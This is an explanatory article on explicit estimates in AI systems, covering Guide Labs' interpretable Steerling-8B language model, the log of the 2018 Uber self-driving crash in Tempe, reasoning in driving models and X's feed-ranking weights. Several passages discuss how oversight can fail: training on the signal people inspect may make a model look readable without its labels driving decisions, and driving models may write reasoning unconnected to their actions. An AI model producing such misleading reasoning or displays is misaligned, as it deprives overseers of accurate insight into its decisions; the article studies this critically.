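Here k_i and K_i are the activation and embedding of labelled concept i, u_j and U_j are those of discovered concept j, and ε is the remainder. The output head is linear, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed list of weights, W_y, for each token y. The logit therefore splits into the same three parts:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

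Labelled concept i contributes k_i·(K_i·W_y). Suppose the model is completing "The landlord must return the" and is choosing between "deposit" and "keys". With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Source of the score | "deposit" | "keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord concept, activation 0.8 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Other labelled concepts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 4.0 | 4.5 |
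| Remainder | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Logit | 8.0 | 7.0 |

A one-point lead in the logits makes "deposit" about 2.7 times as likely as "keys". If an operator sets the tenant-landlord activation to zero and changes nothing else, the logits become 6.0 for "deposit" and 6.6 for "keys", which makes "keys" about 1.8 times as likely.

The three parts add up to h because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model therefore gives each token the same logit as it would if h went straight to the output head. The module breaks the logit down but doesn't restrict what contributes to it, so information can bypass the concepts through the remainder. An edit works only if the software keeps the remainder at its old value, because recomputing the remainder would undo the edit.

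*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a stricter original plan, in which the module passed on only k̂ + û, cutting the direct path from h to the output. Guide Labs later kept the remainder to protect performance. To discourage the model from relying on it, training randomly blanks out some of the remainder, at a rate of 10% for most of the run and 30% in the final stage.

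### Where the labels come from

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report of June 2026, describes how Guide Labs labelled a training corpus of a trillion tokens, which was too large to label by hand. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, Guide Labs grouped the resulting 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the language model named the clusters. A smaller model then labelled the whole corpus.

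These labels record that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, not at which token. During training, the model's estimate for the passage is the probability that the concept appears at least once,

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k_1)(1 − k_2)…(1 − k_T)

where k_1 to k_T are the concept's activations at the T tokens. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough to satisfy this, so the labels only loosely determine which word a concept belongs to.

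The labels are also fairly noisy. A language model rated how relevant the automatic labels were to new passages, giving them an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. The concept names did better in a small study with people. Eight annotators saw the words most typical of a concept and rated possible names for it, across 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts.

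Guide Labs reports that the trained model detects labelled concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962, though the labels it has to match presumably come from the same automatic process. A second test uses a language model to judge whether a concept's name fits the tokens whose logits the concept raises most. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5, slightly below the 3.87 that Guide Labs had predicted from smaller models. Larger models generally scored higher, which is the basis for the company's claim that interpretability improves with scale. But Steerling-8B's score peaked near 4 in the first third of its main training run and then slipped to 3.73.

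### What the module costs

Guide Labs measured how the module affects performance by training small models with and without it. Some generated text from left to right and others filled in blanks. At equal training compute, the models with the module had a slightly higher loss, and the gap did not widen as compute grew. This is the best evidence of the module's effect on performance because the paired models otherwise share the same design and data.

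It is still an extrapolation for Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest small model with the module. The trend among the small models predicted a loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gives the correct token roughly 10% less probability than expected. Without an otherwise identical model that lacks the module, it is impossible to tell whether the module caused the shortfall.

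Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with older open models on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
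| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company concludes that Steerling-8B beats models with comparable training budgets. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on the overall average only because of GSM8K, where a final training stage with more mathematics raised its score from 14.0 to 44.4. It is also well behind LLaDA, another model that fills in blanks. These comparisons are weak evidence about the module, since the models differ in their training data and in many other ways.

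Making the model depend entirely on its concepts seems to reduce performance more, since the HellaSwag score was lower without the remainder. However, Guide Labs reported that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

### How much of the prediction has a name

On average, the concept module accounts for 87.6% of a prediction and the remainder for 12.4%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calculates this share as

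(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "deposit" in the example above, the share is (3 + 4)/8 = 87.5%, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average, but the labelled concepts supply only 3 of the 8 points. The share would still be 87.5% if they supplied 0.1 points and the discovered concepts 6.9. Guide Labs' figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction passes through concepts with human-given labels. That part could be small, because the discovered concepts are trained to reproduce everything in the hidden state that the true labels leave unexplained.

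Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also understate a large contribution from the remainder. If the labelled concepts add 10 points, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the concept module gets a share of 95%. But the logit is only 2, and half of it comes from the remainder.

### Auditing a harmful answer

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) sets out an audit in two stages. The auditor first identifies the concepts that contributed to a harmful output and retrieves similar passages from the training data. The auditor then suppresses those concepts and runs the model again. The retrieved passages are only clues, because they are chosen by similarity, which cannot establish that a passage caused the output.

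In Guide Labs' worked example, a user asks for dangerous instructions and the model provides them. To fix this, the company records the pattern of concept activations that accompanies a standard refusal and imposes it on the harmful request, rather than suppressing the concepts behind the answer. The model then outputs the refusal. This is good evidence that replacing the whole pattern can control the output. It doesn't test whether an auditor can identify the concepts that led to the harmful answer, since the same replacement would work without knowing them.

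Guide Labs also tried suppression and refusal patterns on a sample of harmful requests, and the share that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The company says this is a larger effect than fine-tuning with 10,000 corrective examples, but it fine-tuned a different model, LLaMA-8B, so the comparison is only rough. It did not report the effect on harmless requests, which is a serious omission because an operator could reduce harmful answers to zero by imposing the refusal pattern on every request.

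The closest measurement of side effects is in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026). Nguyen added 100 concepts to the model's output, with 20 prompts for each, and a language model judged the results. The average score for the presence of the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell by about 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371.

In the method that the technical report describes, the software adds a concept by adding its embedding to the activations of earlier layers, as in ordinary steering, and not just by editing the displayed number. This worked poorly after the main training run. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. On a combined score for expressing the concept and writing well, with a maximum of 2, steering scored 1.020, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156. Guide Labs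 then trained the model to respond to steering by rewarding it for activating the injected concept and for choosing words typical of it, which raised the steering score to 1.148. Successful steering of the finished model is therefore partly a result of this training, which makes it weaker evidence that the model already used those concepts in its ordinary predictions.

### An outside test

All the results above come from Guide Labs, but Basu and colleagues tested the model independently on the same 400 patient cases they gave to Qwen. Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the 144 hazardous cases (35%) and 78 of the 256 harmless ones (30%), so it barely distinguished between them.

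For each case, the researchers chose the 20 labelled concepts most associated with successful detection of that kind of hazard and changed their activations. They measured the effect on physician-written cases. Setting the concepts to zero corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29. The difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant, and no setting of the hazard concepts corrected more cases than it spoiled.

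Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output, partly because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. This is weak evidence, because the other 0.08% amounts to about 27 concepts, close to the 32 that the design keeps for each token. The failed edits are also hard to interpret, because the model was close to guessing. If it had answered every case afresh and flagged the same 36% of the physician's hazards, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 correct detections, much as the random edits did. The experiment does count against the promise that editing named concepts will repair a model's mistakes. Testing whether the concepts influence its answers would require a task that the model can do.

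### Whether the concepts are reasons

A critic on LessWrong, in a post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, points out that the module reads the network's final hidden states. The layers that compute those states are as opaque as those in any other language model. If Steerling-8B had to decide whether a landlord may keep a deposit, its earlier layers would have to work out the answer, and the module might then display "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" whichever side the answer favoured.

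The training labels encourage this because they describe the passage the model is filling in. A labelled concept is therefore closer to a subject heading for the coming words than to a reason for choosing them. About 33,600 of the 33,732 labels describe content. Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 concern demographic groups, and only 8 relate to alignment.

The critic also argues that Guide Labs is using "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model on the signal people use to inspect it. If training rewards activations for matching labels, the model may look readable even though the labels have no effect on its decisions.

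One of the developers answered the same objection on the programmers' forum Hacker News, saying that the output head is linear and uses the concepts directly, so a formula gives the exact effect of any concept on any token's logit. This is a good reply to the charge that the concepts have no effect, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges this distinction and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The formula would still give the concept's exact contribution, but the label would describe only part of it.

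Guide Labs tried to prevent such leakage by often giving the output head the true labels instead of the predicted activations during training. It phased this out in the final stage, because true labels are unavailable when the model is in use. From then on, training could again reward predicted concepts for carrying extra information. None of the company's four main interpretability measures compares the information in a predicted concept with that in the true one, so they cannot show how much leakage there is.

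Another commenter on Hacker News imagined a language model that controls an industrial plant and causes an accident by raising the temperature too far. The display shows concepts about temperature and industrial processes. The operator weakens the temperature concept, and in a simulation the model no longer makes the same mistake. The commenter doubted that a regulator should accept this as proof of safety, because a system this complex may respond quite differently in another situation. The doubt is reasonable, because the formula is exact for one token and one hidden state, but new sensor readings would produce a new hidden state through the layers that nobody can read.

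## The Uber crash in Tempe: object labels and predicted paths in the log

The industrial accident in that example is imaginary, but investigators have used a system's explicit estimates to explain a real death. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and it logged estimates of what she was and where she was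 going.

### From sensors to brakes

The car's cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an object and tracked its position. The software then labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The label determined the object's goal, meaning where things of that kind usually go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's driving plan.

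The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. It could still use a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict a crossing, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian", and it never gave Herzberg that label.

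The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No response to her |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No response |
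| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Slow down for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Steer past her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer past; suppress braking for one second |
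| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

### How a moving person came to look static

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and disregarded its tracking history. The software needs at least two positions to calculate a velocity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 20 feet from the car's lane and 15.5 feet from it a second later. From both positions, the software can calculate that she is moving toward the lane at 4.5 feet per second and will reach it in about 3.4 seconds. If her label changes between the two readings, the software can use only the second position, so it predicts that she will stay 15.5 feet away.

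The lost history doesn't explain every error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, but the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane when she was walking across it. The goal probably caused this error, because vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane. The history covered only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, which may have been too little to outweigh the goal.

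At 1.5 seconds, the software treated Herzberg as a static object and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle again and predicted that she would travel in the car's lane, because she was now in it. It detected the danger but had never predicted that she would cross the road.

### What the one-second suppression did

By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not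 alert the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained after that one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone and braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The reduction is small because, under the jerk limit, the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

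The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had detected the emergency. In 17 of the simulations, slowing the car gave Herzberg enough time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

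### What the log gave investigators

Video and speed data alone would have shown that the car failed to brake for Herzberg, but not whether the cause was a sensor that missed her, a wrong prediction or faulty brakes. The log showed that the sensors had detected her in good time. Investigators could also use it to see when the system made each wrong estimate and which design rule then kept the car from responding.

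Uber changed those rules before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

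This claim is believable, since the NTSB calculated that the car needed only 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. But it is weak evidence about the changed rules. Uber's engineers knew the scene in advance, and the *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the NTSB investigation, notes that the new software contained other changes. The new software labelled Herzberg correctly, which the new rules for predicting paths and braking do not explain. To test the rule on tracking history, engineers would have to keep the old, unstable labels and change only that rule. They can do this because the estimates are explicit, so the logged labels can be fed back into the later steps.

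The log shows that the label switched between "vehicle" and "other", but not what in the lidar data caused the switching. The log also came from Uber. The NTSB checked the car's recorded movements against Volvo's own recorders, but it couldn't check the labels or predicted paths this way because Volvo's recorders didn't hold them.

### Estimates that nobody read in time

The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. Displaying the labels would hardly have helped someone who wasn't looking, and they changed too quickly for a person to interpret. An automatic check might have been more useful, because a label that keeps changing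 means the software has failed to identify the object, which is a reason to slow down.

Uber could also have studied the estimates before anyone was hurt. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Logs of those encounters would probably have shown that changes in an object's label disrupted its predicted path.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause doesn't mention labels or paths, but the NTSB separately found that Uber had not managed the risk from its software's known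 limitations.

Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving group had a technical system safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. Uber replied that it did have safety policies and procedures (Beene and Levin, 2019, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*). These faults explain why there was so little to stop an ordinary error in unfinished software from killing a pedestrian, and no record of labels and paths could have revealed them.

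### What end-to-end systems still estimate

Many developers have since moved towards end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard, a conclusion that also suits its commercial interests.

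Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixture of the two approaches. The parts of its model pass unnamed embeddings to each other, but the model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road layouts. Waymo uses these to check the system's driving on the road, run simulations and provide feedback in training. A separate layer in the car checks the trajectories the model generates.

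This resembles a side-path wiring, because the embeddings also reach the decoder that plans the trajectory. The car might therefore avoid a pedestrian who was missing from the list of objects, which would help in a case like Herzberg's. But after a crash, the list might not explain what the car did. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the same decoder also predicts the behaviour of other road users. Unlike in Uber's system, where the driving plan used the predicted path, a prediction in Waymo's could be accurate without having influenced the trajectory. Waymo's post does not report how much the trajectory changes when someone edits an object or a prediction.

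Tesla has published less about this. The trade site Teslarati reports that the company built tools to make its network interpretable and testable, but this does not establish that its driving depends on what the tools display. Explicit estimates have a more definite role in the research model described in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026), which generates several candidate trajectories and scores each on qualities such as safety and efficiency. A log of the scores could help explain why the model selected one path, but it would not show which objects the network had detected.

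Other developers have the model describe its decision in words. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes a short explanation, such as that it should slow down for a pedestrian, and then generates a trajectory with that text as an input. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, made the reasoning and the actions 37% more consistent with each other. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo models before and after such training, and found that the trajectories often improved even when the reasoning had not. They also point out that a model can write reasoning that is perfectly consistent with its action while computing the action without using the text.

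*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that the trajectory shifted 5.3 times as much when the explanation also changed. A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning sign, but the result doesn't show that the explanation controls the car, because a disturbance large enough to change the explanation may also change the trajectory directly.

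A better test leaves the images alone and edits the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They measured how far each edit moved the trajectory on average, subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. The table shows three of the models. Its last column counts the scenes in which the unedited text stated a direction and the trajectory ended on that side.

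| Model | Changing the stated decision, relative to blanking the cameras | Deleting the text, relative to blanking the cameras | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

The Alpamayo models respond more to the content of their text, but the direction given in the text predicts the side where the trajectory ends no better than chance. This may partly reflect the measure, since a car that moves right to pass a truck on a left-hand bend can still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's text nearly always matches its trajectory, but altering the stated decision changes the trajectory less than deleting the text does. The text and the trajectory may both follow from the same images and driving instructions. If AutoVLA crashed, its written reasoning would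 probably match what the car did, but investigators would have little reason to treat that reasoning as the cause.

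## X's "For You" feed: predicted likes, replies and blocks

Explicit estimates have a more definite role in social media feeds than written reasoning has in driving models. X (formerly Twitter) fills its default "For You" feed by predicting what each user will do with each post and combining the predictions into a score. Anyone who has the predictions and the weights can recompute that score exactly. It is harder to tell why the system made a prediction, or whether a predicted reply means the user wants to see the post.

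### From predictions to a ranking

According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from other accounts that seem to match the user's history. It removes some of them, such as posts by authors the user has blocked. A neural network then reads the user's history and outputs the probability of each of 15 actions for each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting, pausing on the post, and muting, blocking or reporting. The score is

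score = Σ w_i·P(action_i)

where w_i is the weight of action i. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so they push a post down the feed.

Twitter published a set of weights in 2023 and soon changed the one for replies. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply was at first worth 27 reposts. The updated list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a reply a weight of 13.5. That change could reverse the order of two posts, such as a stranger's provocative opinion (post A) and a friend's holiday photo (post B). The table below uses the real weights with invented probabilities.

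| Action | Weight | Probability for post A | Probability for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 27, later 13.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Score with a reply weight of 27** | | **1.190** | **1.025** |
| **Score with a reply weight of 13.5** | | **0.650** | **0.755** |

The provocative post ranks first under the old weight and second under the new one, although no prediction has changed. The order flips at a reply weight of 18.75.

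Negative weights can be much larger. The newsletter Hello AI puts the 2023 weight for reporting a post at about −369. If the network predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report post A, the post would lose 0.369 points and fall below post B even under the old reply weight. Likes alone would make up the loss only if the probability of a like rose by 74 percentage points.

The feed depends on more than the score. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and removes spam and violent material after ranking. These side paths are separate, named steps in the code, unlike the unexplained remainder in Steerling-8B, so an auditor can see that they exist and, with enough data, measure what each one does.

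### What the 2023 release revealed

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute and thought the formula was the most important part of the release, because no major platform had published one before. Twitter stored the formula's weights separately from the code because engineers adjust them often, so it had to publish them separately too.

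The formula showed outsiders that negative feedback, such as choosing "not interested", had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by giving it. Narayanan also concluded that Twitter did not seem to predict passive behaviour such as pausing over a post, and welcomed this because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. That conclusion may have been wrong. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the algorithm's ten predictions. The 2026 list explicitly includes pausing on a post as a separate action.

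But the release wasn't enough to work out why Twitter had recommended a particular post to a particular person, or why some kinds of content spread further than others. That requires the trained models, which Twitter withheld along with their training data to protect users' privacy. It also withheld the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because people might use it to evade detection. Narayanan considers this a significant omission, since platforms increasingly reduce the reach of borderline posts without telling anyone.

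The published code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. The effect on how many people saw those posts can't be calculated from the multiplier alone, because it also depends on which other posts they compete with and how users respond. Only Twitter could measure the effect, by running an experiment.

*Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reports that some critics went further, complaining that the code lacked the data needed to understand it. That is a fair objection to calling the whole system open, but even without the data, the weights showed how many likes Twitter considered equal in value to one reply.

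In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from 1,730 ranked timelines and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the same users followed. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones, by far the largest gap for any account. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's posts, which Musk denied. The formula alone isn't enough to tell who was right, because the network might have predicted unusually high engagement with those posts. A log of the predictions and final scores would help a great deal, because scores higher than the weighted sums would mean that something outside the formula had raised them.

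### The 2026 releases

Twitter's older ranking model relied on features that engineers chose. In a 2019 post for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, Twitter's engineers described thousands of them, such as a tweet's age and whether it contained an image. On January 20, 2026, X published code for a replacement based on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind xAI's language model Grok. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb. The network learns what to recommend from records of what users did, but it still outputs a named probability for each kind of action.

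X published the other parts of the system in stages.

| Release | Weights in the formula | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately from the code | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Named in the code, values missing | Small version published |
| August 2026 | Published | Full version not confirmed |

PPC Land (2026) reported that in January the documentation described positive and negative weights without giving their values, and that X did not provide a trained model. Researchers told Engadget that the release offered little help to anyone trying to understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

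The May release added a small, trained two-layer model, in a file of about 3 GB, and a program to run it. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, but the file with their values was still missing. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale counted 22 weighted actions in the same code, more than the 15 in the documentation.

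*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its working weights to the published code on August 13. Its headline claim is that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. A TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot also describes the release as including the parameters that weight different signals. Antipov lists the ranking model among the published code too, but the published model may not include everything the full network learned in training.

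Outsiders also need to know whether X runs the system it published. In July, Musk promised to invite third-party reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers would have to repeat the check, since X can change its weights at any time.

### Explicit predictions, implicit reasons

Because the weights are published, an auditor who had X's predictions could fully explain the last step. If the network gives post A a 4% chance of a reply and the weight is 13.5, the prediction adds 0.54 points. But the auditor couldn't tell from these numbers why the network estimated 4%. The user may enjoy the subject, may often quarrel with people of the other party, or may simply resemble other users who replied. Whatever the network has learned about the user's interests or politics remains an implicit estimate.

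This makes some kinds of bias harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that a preference for Musk's posts was directly visible in earlier versions of the code, whereas biases in the new system would be inside the trained model. If that model had learned to favour an author or a party, the preference would appear only as slightly higher probabilities for certain posts.

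An auditor could still test for such a preference by changing only a post's author and recording how the probabilities change. X's design makes this easier because the network scores each post without access to the other candidates, so changing one post doesn't affect the others' scores. The small public model is useful for practising the method, but the test needs the full trained model because the small one may have learned different preferences.

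The code contains at least one explicit estimate about the user as a person. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step that guesses the user's gender and records a confidence score. The step's presence in the code doesn't establish that it affects the ranking.

### Whether a predicted action measures a preference

X can easily check whether its predictions are accurate, because it can see who replies to what. The reply prediction is therefore correctly labelled. The problem is that X adds the predictions up and treats the total as a measure of what is relevant to the user. A user may reply to a post because it made them furious, and the formula gives that reply the same weight as a reply to a friend. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) nevertheless describes the system as predicting "preferences".

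Milli and colleagues tested how much Twitter's engagement-based ranking differed from what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, some of whom took part up to four times. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked timeline and hid them from the user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see more like it. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

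| Measure | Chronological | Ranked by engagement | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tweets like this, all tweets | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Wanted tweets like this, political tweets | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to the chronological ones overall, but they preferred the chronological ones when the tweets were political. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, and its choices as a whole left users feeling worse about the other political side.

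The political result is statistically solid but small, about the same as if 5 or 6 in every 100 political tweets had moved from "yes" to "indifferent". Users still wanted most of what the algorithm showed them, so engagement is still a rough guide to preference, though a worse one for politics. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Some of the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines may also come from which posts the system considered, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the formula's weights. The chronological timelines drew on accounts that users followed, while the ranked ones also brought in strangers. Accounts that users followed posted 57% of the ranked tweets and 69% of the chronological ones. The experiment also tested the 2023 algorithm, so its numbers don't carry over to the current network.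 *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports newer research with a similar theme.

### The case for using behaviour

Economists often trust what people do (revealed preferences) over what they say they want (stated preferences). Milli and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version of their paper that people may give the answer they think the researchers hope for, and that survey answers may not predict behaviour. For example, someone may ask for more serious news and then scroll past it every day. Data on behaviour is also far more plentiful, because X observes what people do whenever they use the site, whereas few users fill in surveys.

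Twitter's randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. That could reflect compulsion as easily as satisfaction, but engineers writing for TensorFlow reported that users surveyed were also more satisfied when the best tweets came first. Twitter had an interest in that result, though the finding is consistent with the small overall preference for the ranked timeline in the later experiment.

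A related objection is that a feed merely reflects what its users have taught it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court (2025)* notes that critics often raise this against audits that use automated accounts. The objection is weaker against an experiment in which real users rated tweets from their own timelines and said they wanted some of them less. It still partly applies, because survey answers don't necessarily reflect what people want better than their behaviour on the feed does.

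Milli and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about stated preferences. They built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user rated most highly out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's timeline, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they reduced it greatly without showing users more tweets from their own side. These were simulations with a small pool of tweets, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results.

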